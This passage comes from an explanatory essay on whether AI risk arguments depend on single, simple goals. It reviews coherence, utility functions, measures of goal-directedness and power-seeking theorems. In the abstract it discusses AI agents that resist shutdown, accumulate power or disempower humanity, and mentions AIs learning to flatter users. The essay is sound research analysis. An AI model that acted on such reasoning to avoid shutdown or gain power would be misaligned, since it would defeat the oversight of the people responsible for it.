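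thezvi agrees with MIRI that Amodei attacks a position nobody holds, and adds that power is useful for one narrow goal or for a set of complex ones. But he then says that for a sufficiently advanced AI, a set of complex goals "collapses to the same thing". If he means that one utility function can represent the whole set, he is right, provided the agent is coherent. It does not follow that the set becomes one *narrow* goal. A function with a hundred terms still has a hundred terms. So this defence of the argument contains the same confusion that it accuses Amodei of.

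The defenders quoted here don't claim that advanced AI will want only one thing, but Amodei did not invent the single-goal AI he criticizes. He could have found it in Omohundro's sociopath, Bostrom's paperclip factories, or the Alignment Forum's own description of a machine with one simple goal.

### Why the two ideas run together

Single-goal examples may have come to stand for coherent agents partly because a utility function gives each outcome a single number, which is easy to mistake for a single goal. Heylighen objects to squeezing complex requirements into "a simple value measure", and gives test scores and publication counts as examples of "conventional utility functions". A university that promotes whoever has published the most papers is using a crude measure, and Heylighen is right that this encourages people to publish thin and repetitive work. In decision theory, though, the university's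 utility function would cover everything it cares about, including the papers' quality, and the number of papers would be one input among many.

The paperclip maximizer, whose utility function is the best known in discussions of AI, makes it especially tempting to mistake utility for an amount of something. A utility normally isn't the amount of anything, because its zero and scale are arbitrary. But if an agent wants only paperclips and values each as much as the last, we can choose the zero and scale so that its utility equals the number of paperclips. Few other utility functions can be read as a count of objects.

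The word "maximizer" may also mislead people. In everyday speech, we maximize profits or floor space, so a maximizer sounds like something that always wants more of something. In the mathematical sense, one can also maximize a function that is highest when a room is at exactly 20°C, so that heating the room further lowers the function's value. The word can't be the whole explanation, because Omohundro's talk leaves much the same impression without calling the chess robot a maximizer.

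The third explanation, that short examples are good for teaching, has the best evidence. Yudkowsky gives this as the reason for talking about one goal. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew can easily understand the chess argument and explain it to his friends. The nephew probably couldn't do this if the example used a goal with a hundred terms that level off at different rates.

This explains why writers choose such examples, but not why readers take the single goal to be part of the theory. Physics teachers use frictionless planes, yet few students conclude that physics applies only to surfaces without friction, because they later do problems with friction. Readers about AI risk may never reach an example with several goals, and the arithmetic of a single number gives them no reason to look for one. This seems the most likely explanation of how the confusion spread, although nobody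 appears to have surveyed readers.

### The objection to fixed goals

In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist asked on LessWrong why people assume that AGIs (artificial general intelligences, machines about as capable as humans in all areas) will optimize for fixed goals. He calls the design they assume a wrapper structure, in which a fixed final goal sits outside the rest of the mind and directs everything the mind does. He accepts that an agent with this structure would try to protect its goal, but says this "does not explain why the structure would emerge in the first place".

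This objection concerns stability and the goal slot, and coherence requires neither. A coherent agent's preferences can change. The goal slot is an assumption about how a mind works, and it is not among the five properties that define the paperclip maximizer: coherence, a single goal, a simple goal, insatiability and stability. Even if Nostalgebraist is right about both, an AI could still be coherent at every moment.

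Some people replied that more stable agents would tend to be more powerful, because they would not waste effort undoing their earlier work. Nostalgebraist doubts this. In his experience, an optimizer with nothing to restrain it makes choices that look excellent by its own measure and terrible by almost any other. He gives three examples:

- He uses gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network to improve its score, nearly every day. But he never simply accepts the result. He examines it, notices that the score was misleading or the data inadequate, changes something and tries again.
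- If he managed a team, he would not want its members to write down the project's goal as a formula and then pursue it ruthlessly. He would want them to take small steps, check in with him and each other, and mostly stay close to methods that already work.
- Governments place checks on the power of leaders, although one alternative would be to look for a really good dictator.

These are good reasons to be wary of a powerful optimizer with an incomplete measure of success, but they don't show that coherence is at fault. The network's score omits something nostalgebraist cares about, so he has to intervene. His own behaviour, training and checking and retraining until he likes the result, could be perfectly coherent, because each step makes sense given what he has just learned and what he wants. Of the five properties, this part of his argument criticizes simple goals, or at least goals that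 are simpler than they should be.

He also says that none of us would turn ourselves into a coherent superintelligence without a guarantee that it would share our values, and that an intelligent but incoherent AI would face the same question. A commenter replied that this makes the choice too easy, and that we should ask whether we would build a coherent optimizer if we had all the guarantees we wanted and plenty of time to do it properly. If an AI would build one under those conditions, its caution would only delay the result. The AI might also build the optimizer as a separate machine and leave itself unchanged.

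### The pill

Another LessWrong post argues against "strong coherence", which its author suspects is unnatural for intelligent beings in our universe. The post defines strong coherence informally as having final goals that never change, and more formally as choosing actions to maximize the expected value of "a single fixed utility function". In the comments, the author describes it as maximizing "a simple unitary utility function".

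Of these adjectives, "fixed" adds stability to coherence, and "simple" adds the requirement of a short description. "Unitary" is less clear. It could mean that one function represents all the agent's preferences at a given time, which adds nothing to coherence, or that the function covers only one thing, which adds a single goal. Putting it next to "simple" encourages the second reading.

The author asks a commenter whether he would take a pill that turned him into an expected utility maximizer, and adds in a footnote that the utility function would be simple and unitary. The author would refuse, and most people probably would too. But there could be more than one such pill. A person might care about her children, music and justice, and sometimes make inconsistent choices about them. One pill would remove the inconsistencies but leave her caring about all three, in roughly the proportions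 she would choose after careful thought. Another would make her care only about music. Both would turn her into an expected utility maximizer, but the pill described in the footnote is much more like the second.

She might still refuse the first pill so that her values can change as she gets older. The post describes the values of humans and animals as changeable influences that act in particular contexts, and asks why evolution did not produce fixed goals if they are so effective. Fear, play, friendship and love of their young helped mammals' ancestors to reproduce, but mammals value these things for their own sake.

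That list is good evidence that a process which selects for one thing can produce creatures that want many things. It is not evidence that the creatures are incoherent, because an animal could weigh play against safety quite consistently. Despite the phrase in the post's title, the author accepts in a footnote that coherent behaviour, meaning avoiding options that are worse in every respect, does shape how we act on our values. The objection therefore applies mainly to stability and simplicity. It affects coherence only if the influences of different contexts really lead an agent to make conflicting choices.

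### Balancing many variables

Heylighen goes further and objects to utility functions themselves. In his account, evolution has given living things a large collection of mechanisms that each evaluate some aspect of a situation. Taste detects poison, pain signals injury, hormones track energy reserves, and in humans, beliefs and social norms play a similar role. These mechanisms act locally and often conflict. He says an organism never combines them into a single value for each outcome.

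He draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who argued that pursuing a goal usually means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits rather than maximizing one quantity. An animal, for example, needs to be neither too hot nor too cold, and to have enough water and food.

The simplest utility function that can express this gives an outcome 1 if every variable is within its limits and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a plan is then the probability that everything stays within limits. The agent chooses a plan with a 90% chance of this over one that guarantees water but puts food at risk, and so has only a 70% chance.

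A more gradual function can handle variables that interact, which Heylighen regards as a particular difficulty. Let c be the number of degrees by which an animal is too cold, and h the number of meals it is short, and suppose that

U = −(c² + h² + ch)

When the animal is warm and fed, U is 0, its maximum. Being two degrees too cold gives −4, and so does being two meals short. Having both problems at once gives −12, not −8, because the last term makes hunger worse for a cold animal. An agent that maximizes this utility function is coherent, but unlike a paperclip maximizer, it has two goals and gains nothing from extra food once it has enough.

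Heylighen's examples of changing priorities are also consistent with a fixed utility function. He describes an animal that is approaching something when it hears a twig crack, which may mean that an enemy is near, so it becomes afraid and flees. Suppose the animal is approaching food with a utility of 10, meeting an enemy has a utility of −100, and running away has a utility of 0. If the chance of an enemy is 1%, approaching has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so the animal should continue. If the sound raises the chance to 20%, the expected utility of approaching falls to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the animal should run.

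Heylighen also says that we eat without restraint when we are hungry and remember that we want to lose weight when we are less hungry. This is consistent if food is worth more to a hungry person, as it surely is. No utility function could represent someone who, equally hungry each time, preferred cake to fruit, fruit to nothing, and nothing to cake. Heylighen believes that human values are inconsistent in many cases, and that this helps us adapt, but his examples mostly show people responding to their circumstances.

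Random choice is a better example for his argument. He points out that chatbots choose their words partly at random from plausible continuations, and that their answers to different prompts may imply different values. An agent that picks at random between two options when it considers one better does worse in expectation than it could. If an AI makes important decisions this way, it is not fully coherent, however many goals it has.

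Heylighen's remaining argument is that no physical machine could work out which action maximizes a realistic utility function. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than any computer could examine. In the real world there are far more possibilities.

This is true of any machine that tries to examine every possibility. But the goal in his example is very simple, so the difficulty doesn't come from combining many values into one number. Chess programs also beat the best human players while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. Heylighen describes some shortcuts himself, though he thinks they rarely carry over from one kind of problem to another. And the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require an agent to calculate anything. Like Robert the hospital administrator,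 an agent could choose consistently without ever having thought of a utility.

He does have a point against perfect coherence, since a machine with limited computing power will miss some of the best options and make some choices that conflict with others. A commenter in the discussion of strong coherence accepts this but thinks it makes little practical difference, because a superintelligence that falls very slightly short of the ideal would be just as dangerous. How much difference it makes depends on how far short real machines fall, which neither of them establishes.

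Finally, Heylighen argues that nobody could write down a complete utility function for human values. Even with 24 criteria for choosing a product, we would not know how to score elegance, or whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to program values into a machine. But it is a reason to think that such a function would be enormously complicated, which Yudkowsky has long argued and which Heylighen cites him for.

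Most of Heylighen's argument is therefore against goals that are single or simple. He is probably right that an AI obsessed with paperclips would be less adaptable than one with a wide range of concerns. His argument also applies to insatiability, since an agent that keeps its variables within limits may have no use for more. It counts against coherence only where choices are random or contradictory, or where the calculations are too hard.

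### What the defenders expect

Soares has tried to correct the impression that he expects any practical AI to be cleanly organized around a single objective, so that the difficulty is putting in the right one. He expects early AIs to be a mess of kludges, whose behaviour depends on how they settle their internal tensions. In another essay he predicts that AIs will care about "a bunch of correlates of the training signal", meaning things that happened to go along with success in training.

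He expects a mature superintelligence to be "oriented around a particular goal", at least in terms of behaviour. Any coherent agent behaves as though it had one overall goal, if we count its whole utility function as the goal. The agent that divides its resources between paperclips and gardens fits this description too, so the phrase need not describe a paperclip maximizer, although it sounds that way when read alone.

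The comment about heavy and light water under Soares's post supports this interpretation. The commenter takes Soares to mean that capable agents stop undoing their own work, not that they must choose one kind of water. On this reading, an agent could divide production between the two. Soares does not confirm this in the discussion, so "a particular goal" remains ambiguous, but reading "particular" as "consistent" fits the rest of what he says better than reading it as "single". He could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "a particular set of trade-offs".

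Another participant in the discussion questioned the prediction itself. Humans are the only general intelligences we know of, and they remain unsure of what they want. An AI that was unsure which of two kinds of water it was supposed to make might avoid doing anything irreversible until it found out. It could still be coherent, because it could assign a probability to each possibility and act on those probabilities.

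Soares and Yudkowsky are more explicit in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours. Most likely, they write, it "winds up with a whole plethora of preferences", all of which led to a red barn during training.

They compare this with human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things. In an online poll, they asked whether people would pay $1 to have a million children around the world born with one of their chromosomes. Since humans have 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to about 21,739 children. More than 1,500 people answered, and about 49% said no. When the price was $10,000, only 30% said yes. They warn against taking their poll too seriously, since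 Yudkowsky's followers are not typical and the offer came from "a shady superbeing". The poll does at least illustrate the already widely accepted point that most of us are not trying to maximize our reproduction.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, makes a similar argument about squirrels. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to, probably without knowing that winter is coming. The piece speculates that today's AIs are acquiring such instincts, for example an impulse to flatter users, and that a superintelligence built by similar methods would probably inherit "a variety of messy and mistargeted goals".

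These passages reject the idea that an AI must have a single goal, but they are less clear about coherence. An AI with a plethora of preferences may weigh them consistently, yet the supplement also describes humans as "a complicated mess of contradictory urges", and such urges can lead to incoherent choices. A squirrel doesn't show much consistency either when, according to the few studies mentioned, it fails to recover more than 70% of the nuts it hides. The usual explanation is that it forgets where it put them, which doesn't show whether its preferences fit together.

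## Does coherence predict anything about behaviour unless the goal is simple?

Coherence is a property of preferences, so predicting what a coherent AI will do also requires knowing something about what it prefers. Much of the debate over how much we need to know concerns a robot that only twitches. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used this example to argue that we can't predict anything about a machine's behaviour from coherence alone. Most replies add an assumption about the machine's goals. The most useful assumption is that the goals are simple compared with the behaviour they explain. An agent with ten goals can meet this condition, just as a paperclip maximizer can.

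### The twitching robot

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action after every possible history, where a history is everything that has happened so far. For any policy at all, Shah defines a utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

A robot that jerks its arm left or right ten times, in no particular pattern, maximizes a utility function that gives one point for each jerk that matches the robot's own policy. It scores 10, while a robot that departed from that policy once would score 9. An agent that always chooses an action beginning with the letter "A" maximizes a function of the same kind, and so does one that follows a randomly generated policy.

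The construction needs a small repair, which a co-author of an earlier paper on it pointed out to Shah. Suppose the fifth jerk knocks the robot off a table and breaks it, so that it scores 5. If it had jerked the other way, it would have missed one point but survived to earn five more, for a total of 9. The repair is to give the robot no points once it departs from the policy. A robot that saves itself then scores 4, so following the policy is best again.

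The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content even if every agent can be described as maximizing something, because most of its axioms concern gambles and Shah's observer sees none. The observer sees only one history, which the agent chose over the others. The only axiom left to check is Transitivity, and the observer can always satisfy it by ranking the chosen history first. For example, someone who only watched the paperclip agent trade in circles could suppose that it wanted exactly that series of trades.

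Shah later described the theorem as a way of stating an agent's choices compactly. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs to choose between, but if the agent's preferences are transitive, a ranking of the 100 outcomes describes all its choices. If we add gambles, there are infinitely many pairs, and a utility function still needs only 100 numbers, which can take any values. But if each outcome is a complete history of the universe, no outcome ever comes up twice, and the utility function is no shorter than a list of the agent's choices.

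### What the robot proves

Shah was responding to an argument that is roughly that an AI much smarter than us would fix any incoherence before we could spot it, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximizer, and expected utility maximizers are dangerous. The last step fails because the twitching robot is also an expected utility maximizer and is harmless.

One could object that a twitching robot isn't intelligent. Shah replies that it might contain an accurate model of the world that never affects what it does. He agrees that no one would build such a robot. But then our reason to expect AIs with goals is a fact about what people build, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

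Shah's argument does not show that advanced AI will lack goals. He thinks people are likely to build AI that has them, and he has said that his post only limits which arguments one can use to show this. The argument also does not show that every twitching robot is safe. Shah's robot just twitches until it breaks, but a robot that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would have reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

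The post mentions simplicity in one remark. If a machine contains an explicit utility function and maximizes it, Shah expects it to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be relatively simple. This is surely right if "simple" means short compared with a table that lists a utility for every possible history. A robot that sees a red or a green light at each of 300 steps could face 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) sequences of lights, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store a separate entry for each. But a utility function with a hundred terms would fit on a page, so the remark gives no reason to expect a function with only one term.

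### Agents that already want something

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that Shah's argument is about logical possibility, when what matters is which behaviour is likely. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it may make some kinds much more common than others.

She also argues that an agent whose behaviour *could* be coherent may not be, because that depends on what it wants. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy there, and the other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

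A machine can be in the second couple's position. In Grace's example, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. The assistant might have wanted this sequence, but if it wants its owner to have both a good membership and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then both it and its makers have a reason to change it. Rival assistants that don't waste money also have an advantage.

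Grace expects such changes to make agents more recognizably goal-directed. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting to acquire red and blue balls in one exact sequence, or to want something unrelated to the balls. It will waste less and so have more effect on the world. It will also still want both colours, so the pressure Grace describes doesn't depend on the agent having a single goal.

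She cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that humans still make the incoherent choices of the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. If a machine has nothing like preferences, the pressure may not apply to it. A later AI Impacts summary says the pressure requires "some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

With that condition, Grace and Shah mostly agree. In their discussion, they distinguished the step from being intelligent to having goals weakly from the step from having goals weakly to having them strongly. Grace's argument supports the second step, which Shah accepts, though he doesn't know how strong the effect is. He objects to the first step, and questions, for example, whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. A commenter, Rob Bensinger, suggested that "entail" would be clearer than "imply" in the title of Shah's post, since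 people often use "imply" for what is only likely. The title now uses "entail".

A later commenter thought that Shah had missed the point, because training would remove strange preferences about whole histories. If training rewards an AI for the results it achieves, running in circles will earn it low scores, and further training will make it behave more as if it ranked outcomes consistently. Another commenter replied that this is a good argument, but that it relies on a fact about training. The premise Shah said was missing, that the AI cares about outcomes, comes from that fact and not from coherence.

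### Health points

In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Impacts post, Richard Ngo raised a more basic difficulty. Grace relies on the preferences inside an agent, rather than those an observer might read into its behaviour, but nobody has explained what these internal preferences are. Grace suggests in a footnote that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This still defines preferences by behaviour, so Ngo thinks Shah's argument applies to it as well.

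He compares utility to health points in video games. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, so the idea corresponds to something real. But a surgeon trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about what a healthy liver looks like.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, replied that health points would be extremely useful if someone showed that a rational doctor must act as though patients had them. He said doctors could use them to decide whom to treat first, even without an exact definition of damage. Ngo accepted this use but said he was worried about people who use utility functions to think about how to design an AI.

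Both of them seem right. To predict behaviour, as Kokotajlo does, we don't need a full theory of what preferences are. But we do need some way to tell a utility function that explains an agent's behaviour from one that, like Shah's, merely restates it.

### Shorter than the behaviour

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a 2019 LessWrong post, suggests counting a system as goal-directed if the shortest computer program that predicts its behaviour works by treating it as a maximizer of expected utility. For a robot that twitches constantly, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is enough. A program that modelled the world, worked out the consequences of every possible movement and then picked the twitch would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program is different, because assuming that it is trying to win lets us predict a great deal about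 its moves, and that assumption is far shorter than the program's code.

We can use Shah's utility function, "1 for whatever the policy does", to predict behaviour only if we know what the policy does. The function's description must therefore include the entire policy, which makes it longer than that phrase suggests.

Suppose three machines each make 1,000 yes-or-no choices about offers we can see. A bit is the amount of information in one yes-or-no answer, so a plain list of any machine's choices takes 1,000 bits. The other lengths in this example are invented, and they include the instructions for getting from a goal to a choice.

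| Machine | Plain list | Description by utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only paperclips | 1,000 bits | 50 bits |
| Weighs ten things against each other | 1,000 bits | 300 bits |
| Twitches in no pattern | 1,000 bits | Over 1,000 bits |

The one-term goal saves 950 bits and the ten-term goal saves 700. Shah's function for the twitching robot saves nothing, because it contains the whole list plus a few bits for using it. We can also use the two goals to predict what the first two machines will do with offer 1,001, but we learn nothing from the third machine's utility function until we have seen its choice. To predict behaviour, a goal must therefore be simpler than the behaviour, but it can have more than one term.

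If the robot twitches in a regular pattern, a utility function can be shorter than the list and still fail the test. For example, the rule "always say yes" might take 15 bits, and a utility function that rewards always saying yes would take more than that. The utility function therefore has to be shorter than the shortest description that doesn't mention goals, not just the list.

The test can mistake ten goals for one if a single goal predicts nearly all of a machine's choices. Suppose we describe the second machine as wanting only the thing it values most, and this gets 900 of its 1,000 choices right. Listing the 100 exceptions takes about 464 bits, which brings the total to 514. The ten-term description is shorter, at 300. But if there are only 10 exceptions, listing them takes about 78 bits, and the one-term description is shorter, at 128. We would then conclude that the machine has one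 goal and sometimes makes mistakes.

More evidence can correct this mistake. If the exceptions continue at the same rate, there will be 100 in 10,000 choices, and listing them will take about 800 bits, while the ten-term goal will still take 300. After only 200 choices, however, the plain list takes 200 bits, so the ten-term goal fails the test and the one-term goal passes easily. An observer who has seen few of a machine's choices will therefore find a simple goal easier to justify than a complicated one, whatever the machine's actual goal is.

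Lengths also depend on the programming language, as they did for the word "paperclip". The difference in length between any two languages has a fixed limit, however much behaviour we describe. But if that limit is 400 bits, the difference could reverse the result for 1,000 choices, though it would hardly matter for a million.

Shah replied that the test can't support an argument about AI risk because it proves too much. Many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by imagining that the machines want something, but they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. This objection works against a version of the test based on which model is most useful to a particular person. It works less well against a version based on the shortest program, which is the same for everyone who uses the same language. Another commenter added that mice have goals and aren't dangerous,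 so a goal alone can't make something dangerous. The danger grows with how effectively a system pursues its goal, which the test doesn't measure.

The test may also miss some agents that we would ordinarily say have values. "Never lie" is a short rule about actions, but one participant in a related discussion observed that utility theory makes goals of this kind look very complicated. If the rule alone predicts what an honest machine says, the shortest program will use the rule and ignore consequences. Another participant, who defended utility theory, said that what it really predicts is that simple utility functions will explain the behaviour of highly capable agents. He conceded that the usual coherence arguments don't establish this.

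### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018) turn a similar idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. Describing a system as a *device* means saying how it reacts to its inputs, while describing it as an *agent* means saying what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a curve. A thermostat is a borderline case. Describing the neural network in the Go program AlphaGo as a device would take a huge list of numbers, but describing it as an agent takes only a few words, "it wants to win at Go".

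Their method starts by giving the two kinds of description equal probability. It then compares how well each predicts what the system did:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the behaviour's average probability across the candidate goals, and M_device is the same average across the candidate reaction rules. In the most general version, a description of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight.

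They tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate goal was to reach one particular balloon, allowing for some mistakes. The candidate devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their own last move. The odds below follow from the probabilities the paper reports.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
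| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The slow route to the blue balloon got higher odds than the direct route to the magenta one because the blue balloon was hard to get to, so a simple reaction rule would be unlikely to reach it.

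In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned round before it got there, and went to the green one. If each agent could have only one goal throughout, the device description was better by about a trillion to 1. Orseau and colleagues then repeated the calculation for the same movements but allowed agents to switch goals, with a small reduction in probability for each switch. The agent description was then better by about 700 trillion to 1.

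Here the goals change over time, so the result is more relevant to whether goals are stable than to whether an agent has several at once. None of the candidates had two balloons as goals at once, for example with red worth twice as much as green. But the result shows that when a method considers only single goals, an agent with more complicated goals can appear to have none.

The general version favours short goals, regardless of how many there are. It would favour wanting gold and silver equally by weight over wanting to reproduce a national library. In the case of the ten-term machine, the one-term goal starts with an advantage of 250 bits, a factor of 2²⁵⁰, but it loses 464 bits by getting 100 choices in 1,000 wrong.

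### Measuring goal-directedness without counting bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) deals with Shah's problem in another way. It considers only utility functions that depend on chosen features of the world, such as whether a mouse gets its cheese. If those features exclude the mouse's own movements, the function can't just reward whatever the mouse does. The paper mentions a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative, but doesn't use one.

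Their measure is the *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of a policy, or MEG. For a given utility function, they construct models of agents that pursue it with every degree of competence, each as random as its level of success allows. They take the model that best predicts the observed behaviour and compare it with blind guessing:

MEG = average of [log P(action | best model) − log(1 / number of options)], added up over all decisions

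In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also assigns a probability of 0.8 to that move, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Assigning equal probabilities to left and right gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So would a mouse that always went away from it, since the cheese's location would predict its behaviour equally well.

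This formula doesn't give a utility function a higher score for having only one term. When the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest that any function in a chosen class achieves, so adding functions with several terms to the class can raise the score but never lower it.

The measure does favour narrow goals in another sense. Suppose a mouse can go to any of four corners and always goes to the north one. If only that corner has cheese, the mouse scores ln 4 = 1.39 for wanting cheese. If the south corner also has cheese, the goal predicts only that the mouse will pick one of the two, and the score falls to ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69. But "wants the cheese in the north corner" still scores 1.39, although the mouse may just find that corner easier to reach.

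MacDermott and colleagues found this effect in an experiment on a grid of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. As the goal became easier to reach, the best policy's score for the true goal fell. But the highest score for any utility function stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, as it would if those were the only ones. Its goal therefore seemed narrower than it was, like that of the agent that values gardens at a constant rate and spends everything on them.

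Leaving out an agent's actions is also not a fully reliable safeguard, because if the chosen features include a complete record of what the agent did, a utility function can still reward the twitching robot's exact movements. MacDermott and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on which features one chooses, and say that measuring a language model by the text it produces would reveal little. If researchers leave out the features a system's goals depend on, its score may be misleadingly low.

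Later proposals don't require a single goal either. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a model by how fully it uses its abilities on a task that the researchers have set, so it doesn't need to establish whether the model has goals of its own. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) rates agents by the complexity of their goals, on a scale that runs from agents that pursue "a single unified goal" fairly directly to agents that balance many difficult subgoals, and beyond. It suggests measuring complexity by the length of the shortest description of a goal, but its levels mostly track how hard a goal is to carry out, and a goal such as winning at chess can be hard to carry out even though its description is short.

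*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that these measures can't be objective, because they show only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they call their own probabilities subjective. Once an observer has chosen the candidate goals, it is a matter of fact which of them predicts the behaviour best. But an observer who considers only single goals won't discover that an agent has several.

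## Do power-seeking and limitless expansion depend on having a single goal?

A paperclip maximizer never has enough paperclips, so it would turn everything it could reach into more of them and stop anyone who tried to switch it off. An agent could do both with a hundred goals, and might do neither even if it wanted only paperclips. Its behavior depends more on how much it would gain from further resources, and what it would have to risk to get them, than on how many goals it has.

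### The instrumental convergence argument

Bostrom first observes that some things are useful for almost any purpose. A machine with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of proving theorems would both achieve more if they kept running and had more energy. He infers that intelligent agents with very different final goals would probably all seek to survive, protect their goals, improve their thinking and technology, and acquire resources. Later writers often group these means as forms of power.

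Bostrom's definition refers to "the agent's goal" in the singular, but no step of the argument requires the agent to have only one:

| Step | Does it mention the goal? | Must there be only one? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI wants something for its own sake. | Yes | No |
| 2. More power would help it get what it wants. | Yes, since the goal must have some use for more power | No |
| 3. The AI recognizes this. | No | No |
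| 4. By the AI's own standards, seeking power is worth the costs and risks. | Yes, since the answer depends on everything it wants | No, but another goal may count against it |
| 5. The AI is able to get the power. | No | No |

Step 2 does not by itself imply step 4, though it is easy to move from one to the other. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the claim in step 2 Goal Realization and the claim that agents will actually seek power Goal Pursuit. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him too, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time. Cappelen, Goldstein and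 Hawthorne give the example of states, which seek power but may also care at least a little about people in other states.

An additional goal restrains an agent from seeking power only if seeking power would interfere with that goal. This is why other goals hold back the pursuit of money in the bank example, so the example doesn't show that power-seeking needs a single goal. An agent that wants staples as well as paperclips has no more reason to leave our steel alone than one that wants only paperclips. And an agent whose only goal was never to take anything without permission wouldn't rob a bank either.

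Thorstad adds that even Goal Pursuit is too weak to support a prediction of catastrophe. Most people want money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument works only if agents want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Whether they would do this depends partly on how much they have to gain.

### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of step 2. It models an environment as a finite set of states that an agent can move between. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

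Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, A. The right path leads to a junction from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, so in the long run only that state's reward matters. If the four rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a three-quarters probability that going right is best.

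Turner and colleagues don't need to assume any particular distribution. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. With rewards of 10, 7, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. The 10 goes to A, on the left path, in 6 of these and to B, C or D, on the right path, in the other 18. The proof uses the fact that the right path contains a copy of the left one. If an assignment makes left best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right best, so left can't be best under more assignments than right. Right is best under more of them here because the 10 can also go to C or D.

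This result holds for both simple and complicated goals. A reward function that gives 1 to a single end state and 0 to the others is about as simple as a goal can be, and three of the four such functions favour going right. Random rewards are much more complicated, since describing them for a million end states usually takes a list of a million numbers, but more of them still favour the larger branch than the smaller one.

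The result is relevant to power-seeking because these models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches the "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. The best policy for most reward functions is therefore to stay alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's scoring. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents that care about the distant future would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

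The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must choose optimally and always know which state it is in, and the larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one. The most widely applicable version also assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. An agent that cared only about its next step would compare A with the junction, and with independent random rewards it would go right only half the time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

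A move that leads to more power also isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by averaging, over many reward functions, the best reward the agent could obtain from there. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the end state A has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. Yet the first move is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because going to the more powerful state is a detour for the other two thirds.

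### Counting sheep

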